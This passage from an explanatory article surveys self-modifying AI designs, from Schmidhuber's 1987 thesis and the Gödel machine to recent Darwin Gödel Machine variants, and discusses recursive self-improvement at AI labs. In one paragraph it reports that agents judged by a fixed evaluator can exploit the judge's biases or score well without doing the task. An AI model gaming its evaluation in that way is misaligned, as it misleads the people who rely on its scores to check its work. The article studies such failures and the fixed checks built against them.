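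The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, changes how the system chooses parents. It scores an agent by the success of its "clade", the line of agents descended from it, rather than by the agent's own performance. An agent that performs poorly but has excellent descendants can therefore be chosen more often. The 1994 rule had a similar purpose, since it gave a change credit for reward that came after later changes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system has to estimate that value from the few existing descendants, so the theorem does not restore the guarantee.

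Two later designs work on parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) starts from the problem that getting better at a task helps an agent modify itself only if both need the same skills. An agent that gets better at writing poems, for example, may be no better at editing its own code. The new design puts the part that does the task and the part that modifies the agent into one program, and both can be changed.

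*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that the earlier systems keep their evaluation criterion fixed. Agents can then reach the top of the benchmark, exploit a judge's biases or find ways to score well without doing the task. The paper's design evolves the evaluators along with the agents. A new evaluator must pass a check against known correct answers, and the evaluators cannot influence that check.

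| System | Basis for judging a self-change | What the system cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 system | Reward since the change | The rule that undoes changes |
| Gödel machine | A proof of higher utility | The hardware's clock and input storage |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark scores | Language model, benchmark, archive rules |
| Hyperagents | Scores on tasks | The evaluation criterion |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Scores from evolving evaluators | The check on new evaluators |

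Every design that has been run includes some test outside the system's control, as Schmidhuber expected when he wrote in 1993 that not everything could be adaptive. The Gödel machine, the only system in the table that nobody has run, comes closest to doing without such a test.

Work on such systems continues. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents also share experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) adds a comparative form of evolution. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) is about scoring code edits before running them, which could save much of the computation that testing requires. It also cites a score of 78.3% by Liu and colleagues on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7% for Wang and colleagues. The systems used different language models, so the difference does not show that either method of self-improvement is better.

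### Was the 1987 thesis the first concrete design?

In his slides, Schmidhuber contrasts Good's "informal remarks" with his own "concrete algorithms" of 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003, and he counts his 1987 thesis as the first concrete design. The contrast is fair, since Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not include a procedure for self-improvement.

EURISKO, one of the sources for the thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, is a more serious rival because it was a working program. Schmidhuber later described Lenat's system as "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous", which would be a reason not to count it. But the thesis's experiments lacked a concrete case of self-reference. EURISKO has the better claim if the standard is working results, though the thesis has a reasonable claim if the standard is a design that could run without human help and had no fixed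 limit on its meta-levels.

In 2020, Schmidhuber described recursive self-improvement as self-modifying code inside a framework that ensures that only "useful" self-modifications survive. His own criticism of credit assignment in the 1987 systems makes it doubtful that they met this condition. The 1994 system fits the description better, because its fixed test was meant to be that framework.

In the paper on the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber describes the schemes in his 1987 thesis as extensions of Nichael Cramer's genetic programming and of Holland's "machine learning economies", for which he cites Holland's paper on the bucket brigade. This suggests that the thesis used some form of the bucket brigade to distribute credit. The combination may well have been new, but whether the thesis was "first" depends on which features one counts.

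Other researchers sometimes start the history later than 1987. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* traces the idea of a fully self-referential solver that rewrites its own code to the Gödel machine of 2003.

### Two meanings of recursive self-improvement

All the systems described so far are examples of recursive self-improvement in one sense of the term, in which a program changes its own code or learning procedure. Yampolskiy (2015) uses the term this way in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, which surveys types of self-improving software and their computational limits.

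People now also use "recursive self-improvement" to describe AI laboratories using their models to speed up the research that produces the next models. Researchers may use one model to write code and run experiments, then use the results to train a separate model, so no single program has to be self-referential. This is closer to Good's argument, in which one machine designs another.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, discussed this second kind in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure does not measure how much faster the research went, because code is only one part of research, and time saved on it may just leave researchers waiting for experiments or computing power.

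The process sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the difficulty of the next one increases. If every improvement takes 20% more work than the last and makes research 10% faster, the time between improvements grows by about 9% each time, and progress slows even though AI is helping. If every improvement makes research 30% faster instead, that time shrinks by about 8% each time, and progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

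The two meanings would overlap if a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the code that trains its own language model. Zhang and colleagues list this as future work but did not attempt it because training such models takes so much computation.
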